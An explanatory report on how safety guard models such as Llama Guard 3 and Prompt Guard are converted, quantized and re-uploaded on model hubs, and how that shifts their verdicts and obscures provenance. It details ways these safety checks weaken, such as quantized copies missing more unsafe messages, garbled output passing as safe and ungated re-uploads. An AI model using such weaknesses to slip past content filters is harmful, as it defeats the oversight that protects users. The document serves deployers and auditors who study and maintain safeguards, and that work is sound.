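# Repackaged safety models on open model hubs: origin, changes in behaviour and maintenance

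## What a guard model consists of and how it is repackaged

A guard model is a machine-learning model trained to classify prompts or responses as safe or unsafe, and often to name the category of harm. Companies that run chatbots and other AI products place one between the user and the main model, where it can check prompts before the main model answers and check the answers before the user sees them. Several developers, including Meta and OpenAI, publish their guards' weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), so anyone can download a guard and run it on their own machines.

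The downloads come from hubs, which are sites that host and distribute models, such as Hugging Face or the Ollama library. Almost anyone can upload to them. People take a guard as its developer published it (the original), convert it to another file format, shrink it or train it further, and publish the result under their own account. Any such re-upload counts as a copy, even if it is unchanged. The uploader is the person or organisation that publishes the copy, and the deployer is whoever runs a guard in a product. A deployer who installs "Llama Guard 3" may be running Meta's original or an uploader's copy, and the two can classify the same message differently.

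### How Llama Guard 3 reaches a verdict

Meta made Llama Guard 3 8B by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B, a general language model with about eight billion weights. The guard is still a language model, so it takes in text and generates more text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It works as a classifier mostly because of the text placed around the conversation it checks.

That text comes from a chat template, the rule that turns a conversation into the exact input for the model. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* gives the template in full. The template opens with an instruction to check for unsafe content in the messages of one role, either the user or the agent. A list of hazard categories follows, from S1 (violent crimes) to S13 (elections), with S14 (code interpreter abuse) for the 8B model only. The conversation comes next, followed by an instruction to assess only the last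 message from the chosen role. The model should write "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line and, if unsafe, the codes of the violated categories on the second. The deployer must leave out the agent's reply when checking a prompt, but include both when checking a reply, because the prompt gives the reply its context.

Deployers can edit the category list in Llama Guard's template and replace the bare names with their own full definitions. Training put one version of the policy into the weights, and the template includes the policy again each time the model runs.

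Many deployers want a probability as well as a "safe" or "unsafe" label. Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B*, which reprints Meta's model card, describes treating the probability of the first generated token as the probability of "unsafe" and comparing it with a threshold. LuisVasquezBSC, in *Tutorial*, a post on Hugging Face, found that the first token Llama Guard 3 generates is whitespace, so following the card literally gives the probability of a line break. The fix is to add two line breaks to the end of the input, so that the next token is "safe" or "unsafe", and then look up the probability of "unsafe" even if the model chose "safe". For a harmless question about stopping a process in Linux, the result was 0.00004.

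A little arithmetic shows why the score matters for copies. Before it produces probabilities, the model gives each possible token a raw score. Write *m* for the raw score of "unsafe" minus the raw score of "safe". If all other tokens have negligible probability, then

p(unsafe) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m)),

and with a threshold of 0.5 the guard flags a message whenever *m* is above zero. Now suppose that a conversion lowers *m* by 0.1. A message that scored 0.52 on the original (*m* = 0.08) scores 0.495 on the copy, and the verdict changes from unsafe to safe. An input on which copy and original give different verdicts is a verdict flip. The Linux question, with *m* near −10, would need a shift a hundred times larger. How many flips a given amount of damage causes therefore depends on how many real messages fall near the threshold, and that varies with the deployer's traffic and with the threshold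 itself, which Meta leaves to the user.

Other deployers ignore the score. Mozilla.ai's any-guardrail, a library that gives many guards a common interface, handles Llama Guard 3 by searching the generated text for the word "unsafe". According to its documentation page, *Llama Guard*, the library treats a message as valid whenever that word is missing, and it reports no score. An empty or garbled output from a badly converted copy would therefore pass as safe.

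### Guards built in other ways

Some guard models output scores instead of text. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* comes in two small sizes, 86 million and 22 million weights, and detects jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are inputs that try to override a model's safety training or its instructions. The body of the model turns the input into a list of numbers, and a final classification layer converts these into one score for each class, "benign" and "malicious". The input is a plain string of at most 512 tokens, with no template or list of hazards. Meta advises deployers to split longer prompts and scan the pieces in parallel.

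With this design, the template can no longer cause errors, but the result depends on the classification layer and the order of its labels. Mozilla.ai describes *Prompt Guard 2* as using position 0 for benign and position 1 for malicious. Software that assumed the reverse would let attacks through and block benign input.

A newer kind of guard lets the deployer supply the policy. OpenAI released two of them in October 2025, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. Each takes a written policy and a piece of content, reasons step by step about how the policy applies, and outputs a conclusion together with the reasoning. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) contrasts this with traditional classifiers, which are not given the policy and have to infer it from thousands of labelled examples. A deployer can change the rules by editing the policy, without retraining the model.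 However, this approach takes more time and computing power, and OpenAI concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better.

The input format matters a great deal when copying such a model. OpenAI trained both models on its own conversation format, harmony, and the *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b* card says they will not work correctly with any other.

### What has to survive a conversion

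Most copies made for local use are GGUF files. The National Archives' *GGML Universal File (GGUF)* entry dates the format to August 2023, when it was introduced in llama.cpp, a free program for running language models on ordinary computers. An original model on Hugging Face is a folder, with the weights split over several large files and the tokenizer and settings in smaller ones. A GGUF file combines all of these in a single file, with a header first, then a list of named fields (the metadata), then the weights. According to the specification from ggml, the software library behind the format, the file is meant to contain everything a user needs to load the model.

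Reproducing a guard's verdicts requires more than loading the model, though. The table lists the parts of a guard and what happens to each in a GGUF copy.

| Part | What it does | In a GGUF copy |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Hold what the model learned in training | In the file, usually rounded |
| Tokenizer | Splits text into the numbered tokens that the model takes as input | In the file, though the built-in version may be less accurate than the original |
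| Chat template | Builds the exact input text | An optional metadata field, which can hold more than one template |
| Output layer | Produces the scores for the next token or for each class | In the file, often at higher precision than the rest |
| Threshold | Separates safe from unsafe | No standard field; usually in the deployer's own code |
| Policy text | Lists and defines the categories of harm | Inside the template for Llama Guard; supplied by the deployer for gpt-oss-safeguard |
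| Licence | Sets the terms for use and redistribution | An optional metadata field |

The GGUF specification requires general metadata fields for the architecture type, the quantization version if the weights are quantized, and the data alignment. It also requires fields specific to each architecture, which for Llama models include the context length and the number of layers. It only recommends the fields for the chat template, the licence and the parent model, so a file without them is still valid and will load.

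Repackagers also distribute some parts outside the file. The company TensorBlock publishes a GGUF copy of Llama Guard 3, and the model card, *Llama Guard 3 8B GGUF*, prints the template as text for people to paste into their own programs. The printed version is for checking user prompts. A deployer who wants to check responses has to know to change the role and add the agent's reply.

### Quantization

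The largest change in most copies is quantization, which means storing each of the model's weights in fewer bits. This saves memory but introduces rounding error.

If a weight is 0.34 and the scale is 0.1, the conversion program divides the weight by the scale to get 3.4 and stores it rounded to 3. When the model runs, the software multiplies 3 by 0.1 to get 0.3. No one can recover the missing 0.04 from the file. Four bits can represent sixteen whole numbers, for instance −8 to 7, so a scale of 0.1 covers weights from −0.8 to 0.7, and rounding changes a weight in that range by at most 0.05. With eight bits, a much finer scale of about 0.0063 covers the same range, and 0.34 comes back as 0.3402.

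The scale must be large enough to represent the largest weight it applies to. If one weight were −3.2, a 4-bit scale would have to grow to 0.4, and 0.34 would come back as 0.4. Quantization programs therefore divide the weights into small blocks, each with its own scale, so that an outlier makes rounding coarser only within its block. Meta's compressed 1B guard uses one scale for every 256 weights, according to a copy of its card on Hugging Face. Each step inside the model adds up thousands of products of weights and inputs. Many of the small rounding errors cancel, but the rest carry through to the next layer and eventually shift the final scores, which is the *m* of the earlier example.

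The labels on GGUF files indicate how heavily the weights were rounded. The number after the Q is the nominal number of bits per weight. In Q8_0, as Hugging Face defines it, 32 weights share a block, and each weight equals its stored whole number times the block's scale. The scale takes 16 bits, which adds half a bit per weight, for a total of 8.5. The K in Q4_K_M marks a newer family of formats. In Q4_K, eight blocks of 32 weights form a larger block. Each small block has a scale and a minimum value, which are also compressed, for a total of 4.5 bits per weight. The final S, M or L stands for small, medium or large and refers to the mix of precisions, since these files store some parts of the model at higher precision than others.

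Because of this mixture, real files do not average a whole number of bits per weight. Llama Guard 3 8B has 8.03 billion weights, which take up about 16 GB at 16 bits, or two bytes, each. TensorBlock's Q4_K_M file is 4.92 GB, or 4.9 bits per weight. The table below gives the sizes of several TensorBlock files and the bits per weight calculated from them. The last column, from Debian's *llama-quantize* manual page, gives the rise in perplexity that each format caused in Llama 3 8B, a general model of the same size. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so a smaller rise is better.

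| Label | File size, Llama Guard 3 8B | Bits per weight | Rise in perplexity, Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 8.54 GB | 8.5 | 0.003 |
| Q6_K | 6.60 GB | 6.6 | 0.022 |
| Q5_K_M | 5.73 GB | 5.7 | 0.057 |
| Q4_K_M | 4.92 GB | 4.9 | 0.175 |
| Q4_0 | 4.66 GB | 4.6 | 0.469 |
| Q3_K_M | 4.02 GB | 4.0 | 0.657 |
| Q2_K | 3.18 GB | 3.2 | 3.520 |

The loss is tiny at eight bits, modest at four or five, and steep below three. It also depends on the quantization method. A Q4_0 file is only 5% smaller than a Q4_K_M file, but its loss is more than twice as large. These figures measure how well a model that is not a guard predicts general text. They are a reasonable guide to which file is closer to the original, but are of little use for estimating how many of a guard's verdicts would change.

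According to llama.cpp's *quantize* documentation, making such a file takes one command to convert the downloaded folder to GGUF and another to quantize it. A free page on Hugging Face does both without any installation. Two uploaders can produce different files under the same label, because the label need not show how the file was made. The *quantize* program accepts an optional "importance matrix", a file that identifies which weights to round most carefully, and has options to override metadata and remove whole layers. It can also quantize a file that is already quantized, with a warning that this can severely reduce quality compared with starting from the 16-bit weights.

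### Why people make copies

People most often repackage guard models to save memory. A guard runs alongside the main model and takes up memory that the main model could use. Llama Guard 3 8B takes up 16 GB, which is too much for many consumer graphics cards even by itself, while the Q4_K_M file fits on most laptops.

Guards are also repackaged to suit particular hardware and software. The uploader Mungert offers eleven versions of Llama Guard 3 on Hugging Face, in *Llama-Guard-3-8B GGUF Models*, and recommends particular 4-bit files for the ARM processors in phones and recent Apple computers. Popular tools for running models locally expect the GGUF format, but Meta published Llama Guard 3 in a different one, so someone had to convert it before users of those tools could run it. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (2026), an evaluation of quantized GGUF formats on Llama 3.1 8B, notes that most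 llama.cpp deployments use such files rather than the full-precision release.

Meta gates its guards on Hugging Face, so users must accept a licence before they can download them, and the hub's record for Meta's *Prompt Guard 86M* lists the approval as manual. The gate applies only to Meta's own page, and an uploader who publishes the same weights elsewhere decides whether to add another. For example, the project-free-llama account offers *Llama Guard 3 1B* under its own name.

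Deployers sometimes use a repackaged copy without knowing it. Modular, a company that makes software for running models, published a command for running Llama Guard 3 8B on its *Llama-Guard-3-8B* page. The command names Meta's repository as the model but loads the weights from a 6-bit GGUF file uploaded by another user, legraphista. Someone who used the command after reading only its first half would believe they were running Meta's release.

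### Two causes of drift

Drift is a difference in behaviour between a copy and the current original. It has two causes, which call for different remedies.

Conversion causes the first kind of drift. Rounding changes the scores, and a conversion can also damage the template, the tokenizer or the output layer. This drift does not grow after the day of the upload, and a better conversion of the same files would reduce it.

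The second kind appears when the developer changes the original and the copy stays as it was. An exact copy is as exposed to this as a poor one. In *template-format*, pcuenq, a Hugging Face employee who also belongs to Meta's organisation on the hub, proposed a one-line change to the chat template of Llama Guard 2 after its release, and another contributor merged it the same day. Copies made before that day kept the old line unless their uploaders updated them. The revision list in Protect AI's *meta-llama / Llama-Guard-3-8B* includes a change to the configuration file and many edits to the card, the latest in March 2025. Most such edits probably don't change the verdicts, but an uploader has to check each one to know. Meta has also replaced whole models. It tells developers to move from the first Prompt Guard to the second, which no longer has a separate label for injections.

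To separate the two causes, a tester needs verdicts on the same inputs from the copy, the original revision that the uploader converted, and the current original. Verdicts that differ between the copy and the old revision were changed by the conversion, and those that differ between the old revision and the current one were changed by the developer. Comparing the copy only with the current original mixes the two kinds of change. It can also hide some changes, when a later update happens to cancel a difference caused by rounding.

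It is hard to tell which revision of the original model a repackaged copy was made from. TensorBlock's card lists the exact build of llama.cpp that its files are compatible with, but not the revision of Meta's repository they came from. GGUF has fields for a parent model's name, version and address, but uploaders can leave them empty.

### What people disagree about

This leads to three disputes. The first is whether the original's test results apply to a copy. Mungert's card offers 3-bit files and reprints Meta's figures for Llama Guard 3, including a false positive rate of 4% on English responses, but the Meta tests reported there cover only Meta's own 16-bit and 8-bit versions. Some people think a careful conversion stays close enough to the original for such figures to apply, while others think every copy needs re-verification, a fresh test on the guard's own task. The second dispute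 is about provenance, the record or evidence of which model and revision a copy came from, who made it and how. Uploaders can declare it, for instance in the base-model tag, an optional Hugging Face field that names the parent model, or outsiders can try to measure it from the copy's weights and outputs. The third is about upkeep. When a developer fixes the original, the copies lack the fix until someone converts the model again, and it is unclear whether the developer, the uploader, the hub or the deployer is responsible for doing that.

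## How copies of guard models spread and how much of their ancestry is recorded

The importance of these disputes depends on how many copies exist and whether a copy's page names the model it came from. Most of the evidence covers models of all kinds on Hugging Face, and there is less evidence about guard models specifically.

### The scale of copying

By the end of November 2026 Hugging Face had more than three million public models, according to *Hugging Face最新报告* (凤凰网, 2026), an account of the company's autumn report. The most detailed map of how such models descend from one another is in *A First Look at Model Supply Chain* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which collected the metadata of all 1,817,398 models that were public on 25 June 2025. Wherever a model's page named a parent, the study recorded the link and the operation that had produced the new model. It found a declared parent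 for 540,838 models, about 30% of the total.

Uploaders on Hugging Face can declare four operations: fine-tuning, training an adapter (a small set of extra weights that modifies a model), merging two or more models, and quantization. Chen and colleagues count adapters as fine-tuning. The last column of the table gives their weekly averages for March to July 2025.

| Declared operation | Models, June 2025 | Share of derived models | New models per week |
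|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, including adapters | 427,475 | 79.0% | 5,413 |
| Quantization | 100,564 | 18.6% | 1,797 |
| Merging | 12,799 | 2.4% | 222 |

At that rate the number of quantized models would nearly double within a year. Growth in GGUF files has probably been faster since then. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a digest of Hugging Face's August 2026 report on open models, reports that the number of repositories declaring the GGUF library grew by 464% over seven months. The number declaring Transformers, Hugging Face's own library for running models, grew by 16%. Some of the GGUF rise may come from uploaders who started filling in the library field, so the number of files may have grown less.

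Most downloads go to the models at the top of the family trees. In Chen and colleagues' data, models that serve as a parent to others drew 82% of all downloads and models derived from others drew 15%, though a model can be in both groups. When they divided each line of descent into thirds, models in the first third averaged 469,382 downloads and models in the last third averaged 1,029. They describe the models at the far end as typically customised or made for deployment, which fits quantized guards, since people run them but seldom build on them.

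### Who makes the copies

Developers make very few of the conversions of their own models. The AI Wire reports 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen, Alibaba's family of open-weight models and the most copied on the hub. Qwen itself published 54 of them, and outsiders made the other 99.8%. Qwen's GGUF files drew about 39.6 million downloads a month, more than five times as many as Llama's, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a Chinese news account of the same report. The 54 official files may well account for a large share of those downloads, but the published totals do not separate them.

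A few accounts make many of the repackaged copies. In April 2026, *Qwen 3.6 27B GGUF Quality Benchmark* (oobabooga, 2026) compared 87 GGUF versions of a single Qwen model from seven uploaders. Three accounts, bartowski, mradermacher and unsloth, had made 70 of them. With so many versions available, a deployer who reports running "the 4-bit version" of such a model has not identified a specific file.

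Unsloth is also an example of a repackager whose copies have become parents of other models. According to the August report, as quoted by Constellation Research, Qwen has 151,448 derivatives on the hub and Google has 82,506. Unsloth, a community account that publishes quantized versions and versions prepared for fine-tuning, ranks third. The report puts Qwen's total at 2.6 times Meta's, which implies roughly 58,000 for Meta. If the ranking uses the same measure throughout, more models descend from Unsloth's repackaged files than from all the models Meta has published.

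If someone fine-tunes Unsloth's version of a Llama model and fills in the base-model tag correctly, the tag names Unsloth's version rather than Meta's original. A reader can trace the model back to Meta only if Unsloth's page also names its source. In a longer chain of copies, every page in between must do the same.

Large companies repackage models too. 华尔街见闻 notes that the chipmaker AMD uploaded many converted versions of very large models in 2026 without releasing an original model of that size. Older data also show a shift away from the original developers. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of weekly downloads from June 2020 to August 2025, found that the dominance of Google, Meta and OpenAI had declined sharply and that unaffiliated developers and community organisations were among those who gained.

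### How many parents are declared

Chen and colleagues tested how reliable the base-model tags are. They sampled 378 of the 24,686 text-generation models in the top tenth by downloads. Two members of the team checked each model's ancestry against developers' websites, code repositories and other documentation, and a third settled disagreements.

Of the 378 models, 177 declared a parent, and 172 of those declarations were correct (a precision of 97.2%). Of the 201 models that declared no parent, 79 were derived from another model. The sample therefore contained 251 derived models, of which 172 declared their parent correctly (a recall of 68.5%). Given the sample size, the true recall among popular models could be about six percentage points higher or lower.

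So declared parents are usually correct, but a missing tag is only weak evidence that a model has no parent, since 39% of the sampled models without a tag had one. If the same proportions held for the whole hub, it would have had about 770,000 derived models in June 2025, compared with the 540,838 that declared a parent. This estimate is rough because the sample covers only popular text-generation models. Obscure uploads, which include most hobbyists' copies, may well have worse records.

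Longer lines of descent are less likely to be fully recorded. If each link had a 68.5% chance of being declared, independently of the others, a reader could trace a model back to its origin 47% of the time across two links and 32% of the time across three. Real tags are unlikely to be independent, because a converter who uploads thousands of models with a script probably fills in the tag every time or never. Some families will therefore have nearly complete records and others almost none.

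Chen and colleagues found two reasons for missing and wrong tags. First, some uploaders, including large developers, overlook the field. Google's page for gemma-2b-it, for example, did not link to the model Google had fine-tuned it from. Second, the form has no option for a change of file format. When the account mlx-community converted Qwen3-0.6B to another format, the hub showed the result as a fine-tune. The uploader of an unquantized GGUF copy of a guard has the same problem and can either leave the operation out or pick a wrong one. A deployer who saw "fine-tune" would wrongly think that someone had trained the guard further.

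Even a correct tag does not record which revision of the parent was used. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) describes the tag's format as a prefix for the operation followed by the parent's identifier, which consists of an account name and a model name. A tester needs the revision to separate the two kinds of drift, and would have to find it some other way.

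The tag can also skip the model that was copied and give an earlier one. The uploader mondk published a copy of Prompt Guard whose model tree lists a distant ancestor instead of Meta's guard.

### What the rest of the page records

Laufer and colleagues drew family trees for 1.86 million Hugging Face models from declared tags. One example, an IBM Granite language model, had 146 descendants over five generations. Of its eighteen direct children, thirteen were quantizations and five were fine-tunes. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tunes, had children of their own. Because the trees depend on declared tags, a copy that names no parent is missing from its family and appears as an original.

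A reader who finds no tag can turn to the model card, but Laufer and colleagues found cards for only 67% of models, with a median length of 238 words. Cards also become shorter further down the family tree, and more of their text comes from templates or automatic generation. The study also found that two models fine-tuned from the same parent had metadata more similar to each other's than to the parent's. Similar pages are therefore poor evidence that one model came from the other, and may only mean that both uploaders used the same template.

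Licences also change as models are copied. Laufer and colleagues found that they tend to shift from restrictive or commercial terms to permissive ones. For example, models under the Llama 3 licence are generally upstream of models under Apache 2.0, which allows almost any use. The new licence sometimes departs from the parent's terms, so a deployer who reads only the copy's page could think a guard has fewer conditions than its developer set.

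The most serious omission from a guard model's card is probably the chat template. In Chen and colleagues' sample, 311 models needed one, and 34% of their cards did not provide it. The model file may still contain the template, but a deployer who finds it in neither place would have to reconstruct the text that lists the categories of harm Llama Guard should look for. Of the same cards, 28% omitted the licence and 83% gave no performance figures, and these were among the most popular text-generation models on the hub.

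### Counting the copies of guards

Guard copies on Hugging Face are hard to count because guards share their task labels with other models. In a Hugging Face listing from 14 June 2026, Meta's 4-bit Llama Guard 3 1B is under text generation, while Llama Guard 3 11B Vision, which also checks images, is under the label for models that generate text from images and text. Prompt Guard is a classifier and belongs under neither. Anyone who wants a total has to search by name or base-model tag.

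A search by name misses renamed copies and picks up unrelated models that mention the guard, and a search by tag misses untagged copies. If uploaders named Llama Guard 3 8B as the parent of 60 copies, and declared its copies at the rate that Chen and colleagues found, there would be about 88 copies in total. Llama Guard 3 8B descends from Llama 3.1 8B, whose family had 13,725 declared members in June 2025, but that figure doesn't help much with the estimate because the guard's copies are a small part of the family and aren't marked separately.

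Counts of a model's derivatives can differ by a factor of two depending on the counting rule. Alibaba told reporters in August 2026 that Qwen had more than 300,000 derivatives (Rai, 2026, *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*), while Hugging Face counted 151,448 in its report of the same month. Growth cannot explain the gap, since Hugging Face's count had reached only about 170,000 by the end of November. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* leaves out derivatives with five downloads or fewer, on the grounds that hardly anyone uses them. That filter would be risky for guard models, because a company may download a copy once and run it for years.

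The table sorts some known copies of Llama Guard 3 by who published them.

| Kind of uploader | Example | What it published |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Meta | An 8-bit version of the 8B guard and a 4-bit version of the 1B guard |
| Company that converts other developers' models | TensorBlock | GGUF files of the 8B guard, from about 3 to 8.5 bits per weight |
| Independent uploader | Mungert | Eleven GGUF versions of the 8B guard |
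| Independent uploader | legraphista | A 6-bit GGUF file of the 8B guard |
| Account that re-uploads an access-restricted model | project-free-llama | The 1B guard, under the account's own name |

Meta's compressed versions have the clearest ancestry because Meta also made the original. The parent of TensorBlock's files is obvious from the name, but the revision is unknown. Someone with access to Meta's page could check whether the files in the project-free-llama upload are the same as Meta's by comparing the two sets byte for byte. This comparison wouldn't work for a GGUF copy, because even a perfect conversion changes the file.

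Hosting companies are harder to place in such a table. Microsoft's catalogue has a page for Llama Guard 3 8B that shows Meta's model card. A customer who calls a hosted guard over the internet may never see the weights, and so may have only the host's statement as a record of the model's ancestry.

Other guard models are probably copied in much the same way as the rest of their model families. Outsiders made nearly all the GGUF conversions in the Qwen family, so a GGUF copy of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard most likely comes from an outsider. For the gpt-oss-safeguard models and Llama Guard 4, the hub-wide figures suggest only that a sizeable share of copies have no parent tag.

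Download counts for guard models are small. In the listing of 14 June, Llama Guard 3 11B Vision had 2,490 downloads and Meta's 4-bit 1B guard had nine, while a 4-bit GGUF copy of Llama 3.2 3B, a general model, had about 18,000. Download counts in such listings cover roughly the last thirty days, which helps explain how the 4-bit guard could have more likes (28) than downloads. Its nine downloads might mean that few people want a very small guard, or that people who want one get it elsewhere because Meta's version is gated and is not a GGUF file.

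### One copy's route to a product

The 6-bit file from legraphista is a good example of how ancestry gets lost, because its history is known almost to the end. That history starts with Meta's release of Llama Guard 3 8B, and up to this point Meta controls the whole record.

The uploader legraphista took some revision of that release, converted it to GGUF and rounded the weights to about six bits each. The hub lists the new repository as a separate model with its own page and download counter. A base-model tag can link it to Meta's repository, with the limits already described.

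Modular's command then pairs Meta's repository with the weights from legraphista's file. This pairing appears on Modular's website but not in the hub's family tree, which ends with legraphista. Meta's repository and the GGUF file can each hold a chat template, and the two templates may differ. Software that took the template from Meta's current release and the weights from an older conversion would run a combination that neither Meta nor legraphista had published.

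The last step is a company that pastes in the command and puts the guard in front of a chatbot. If the company's documentation calls the safety filter "Llama Guard 3 8B", an auditor who looks up that name will find Meta's page and Meta's test results. The auditor may find legraphista's copy from Meta's page through its tag, but can't get from there to Modular or to the companies that followed Modular's instructions. Only someone who reads the command or inspects the file on the company's machine will see every step.

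### What download counts miss

Download counts are an unreliable guide to which copies matter. Friedman, in *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*, points out that they measure how often files are retrieved, not how many requests the model then answers. A company that downloads a guard once, stores it internally and runs it on 500 servers adds one download, while a developer whose automated tests download the same guard forty times a day adds 1,200 a month without protecting any users.

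Download counts are an especially poor guide to how widely models from small repositories are used. The AI Wire reports that 85.6% of models on the hub have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5% of repositories account for 99.2% of all downloads. A guard copy with 150 downloads falls into the first group, but one of those downloads could have gone to a product with millions of users. The counts also omit use through a hosting company's interface. Hugging Face's August report states that all its figures exclude private deployments and requests to hosted models.

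Hugging Face also counts downloads by repository, not by file, although a guard's behaviour depends on which file is used. A total for Mungert's eleven versions would therefore combine downloads of a 3-bit file with downloads of a much more accurate one. A growing share of the traffic comes from coding agents, AI programs that search the hub and fetch models on their own. Some of those downloads lead to a deployment, and others to an experiment that the agent discards within minutes.

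Published commands and configuration files, such as Modular's, are stronger evidence of which copies people run because they name a particular file. They still don't show which copies are used in products, because they record what a company recommended, not how many deployers followed the advice.

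## The case that a good conversion keeps the guard's behaviour

Some people argue that any competent conversion gives nearly the same verdicts as the original guard, because a guard only has to choose between two words and rounding its weights to eight bits barely changes the scores behind that choice. They also point out that developers compress their own guards and publish the results. If this view is right, it matters little that many deployers cannot tell who converted their guard or how.

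Tests of guards mostly use three measures. Recall is the share of unsafe messages that the guard flags. The false positive rate is the share of safe messages that it flags by mistake. F1 combines recall (R) with precision (P), the share of flagged messages that really are unsafe:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

All three run from 0 to 1, and a good guard has a high F1 and a low false positive rate.

### Why rounding should change few verdicts

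Llama Guard 3's verdict depends on a single choice between "safe" and "unsafe", so an error that conversion introduces into the token scores changes the verdict only if it reverses that choice. A chat model writing a long answer chooses hundreds of tokens in a row, and one changed token near the start can change the rest of the answer. The argument is weaker for guards that reason before they answer, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, because a changed token in the reasoning can alter the conclusion.

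Rounding errors at eight bits are also small compared with the weights. The typical error is 0.1/√12, or 0.029, with the earlier 4-bit scale of 0.1, and 0.0018 with the 8-bit scale of 0.0063. If a typical weight in the layer is 0.25, the error is about 12% of a weight at four bits and 0.7% at eight. A wider layer doesn't raise these percentages. When a layer adds up *n* products of weights and inputs, the total error grows only with the square root of *n*, as long as the individual errors are unrelated, and the sum usually grows at least as fast.

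To translate this into verdicts, suppose that the errors shift *m* (the raw score of "unsafe" minus that of "safe") by a typical amount *s*, up as often as down. If a fraction *d* of all messages lies within each unit of *m* around the threshold, then

share of flipped verdicts ≈ 0.8 × *d* × *s*,

where 0.8*s* is the average size of a normally distributed shift. With *d* = 0.02 and *s* = 0.1, about 16 verdicts in 10,000 would flip. With a shift sixteen times as large, which is roughly the ratio between 4-bit and 8-bit rounding errors, the number would be about 256. These inputs are only illustrative. Nobody can calculate *s* from the weights alone, because the errors pass through dozens of layers, so the argument needs measurements.

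Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, compared the internal states that harmful and harmless requests produce in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a chat model closely related to Llama Guard 3 8B. The two groups were 5.67 standard deviations apart in the 16-bit model and 5.42 apart at four bits. This 4.4% drop was the largest that Messenger found at either eight or four bits.

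The result fits the argument but supports it weakly. Messenger's method used only 16 pairs of requests, and the 95% confidence interval for the uncompressed model ran from 4.0 to 10.3. Messenger also found a separation of 5.45 in an "uncensored" version of the same model, which complied with nearly all of 20 harmful requests, so the separation can remain even when the behaviour is lost.

General models show a similar gap between eight and four bits. In *How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?* (2024), a model with 103 billion weights scored 70.6% on non-English maths problems before compression, 69.9% with 8-bit weights and 64.4% with the simplest 4-bit method.

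### Guards tested at eight bits

Meta used a standard tool from the Hugging Face ecosystem to make an 8-bit version of Llama Guard 3 8B that is about 40% smaller than the original. The model card that Microsoft reprints compares the two versions. The table gives the original's figure first and the 8-bit figure second.

| Task | F1 | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts, English | 0.947 → 0.950 | 0.943 → 0.939 | 0.057 → 0.045 |
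| Prompts, multilingual | 0.900 → 0.899 | 0.899 → 0.892 | 0.054 → 0.051 |
| Prompts, tool use | 0.920 → 0.909 | 0.958 → 0.946 | 0.126 → 0.134 |
| Responses, English | 0.939 → 0.936 | 0.931 → 0.925 | 0.040 → 0.040 |
| Responses, multilingual | 0.862 → 0.851 | 0.805 → 0.785 | 0.033 → 0.031 |
| Responses, tool use | 0.825 → 0.827 | 0.884 → 0.865 | 0.176 → 0.155 |

F1 never moved by more than 0.011 and rose on two of the six tasks, but recall fell on all six. If rounding only added random noise, recall should have risen on some of them. The pattern looks more like a small downward shift in *m* for most messages, which makes the guard slightly more lenient. In multilingual responses, the 8-bit guard would miss about 215 of every 1,000 unsafe messages, compared with 195 for the original. A deployer who noticed this could probably offset it by lowering the threshold. Meta ran these tests on its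 own internal data, so outsiders cannot repeat them.

Outsiders can more easily check the tests by Red Hat, a software company that compressed Meta's later Llama Guard 4 12B in three ways. It ran the original and each copy on the same 39 sets from GuardBench, a public collection of safety tests, and published its conversion scripts. *Llama-Guard-4-12B-FP8-dynamic* stores weights in an 8-bit floating-point format, while *Llama-Guard-4-12B-quantized.w8a8* and *Llama-Guard-4-12B-quantized.w4a16* store them as 8-bit and 4-bit whole numbers. Red Hat made the two whole-number copies with GPTQ, which runs sample texts through the model and adjusts the weights to compensate for the rounding. The FP8 copy needed no sample texts, and Red Hat retrained none of the three.

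| Version | Average F1 | Average recall | Sets where recall fell / rose | Largest fall in F1 on one set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.671 | 0.571 | – | – |
| FP8 | 0.673 | 0.573 | 11 / 19 | 0.014 (I-MaliciousInstructions) |
| 8-bit integer | 0.669 | 0.568 | 22 / 10 | 0.034 (I-Physical-Safety) |
| 4-bit integer | 0.665 | 0.563 | 28 / 8 | 0.051 (DecodingTrust Stereotypes) |

The FP8 copy is the best evidence that plain 8-bit conversion keeps the guard's behaviour. Its average is slightly above the original's, and its gains and losses look like noise. The 4-bit copy also has a good average, but its recall fell on 28 of the 39 sets, so it too seems to lean towards "safe". Its recall on the stereotypes set dropped from 0.419 to 0.370. Some of the other large drops involve few messages. The 8-bit integer copy's worst result, on I-Physical-Safety, is three more misses per hundred unsafe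 prompts.

Red Hat doesn't report false positive rates, but precision can be calculated from F1 and recall. On XSTest, which checks for exaggerated caution, precision is about 0.9 for the original and all three compressed copies. On Toxic Chat, it stays between 0.36 and 0.38. Compression therefore doesn't seem to have caused many extra false alarms on these two sets. Several other sets, such as AdvBench, contain only harmful prompts, so they can't reveal false alarms.

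The software used to run the model also affected these tests. Red Hat used a particular version of vLLM, a program for serving models, and had to add bug fixes to it. Someone who runs the same files on an older version might get different results.

### How Meta compressed Llama Guard 3 1B

Meta did much more than rounding to shrink its smallest guard. *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4* (Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues, November 2024) describes a guard of about 440 MB, roughly a seventh the size of Llama Guard 3 1B and small enough for a phone. Meta's model card, which another account re-uploaded as *Llama Guard 3 1B INT4*, explains how Meta made it.

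Meta first ran about a thousand batches of text through the model to find the parts that contributed least. It then cut the model from 16 layers to 12 and narrowed the inner part of each layer from 8,192 units to 6,400, which left 1.12 billion weights.

Removing whole layers damages a model, so Meta retrained the smaller model on the guard's training data. The model learned to match both the correct labels and the scores that the larger Llama Guard 3 8B gave each possible token. This technique, called distillation, substantially improved the results.

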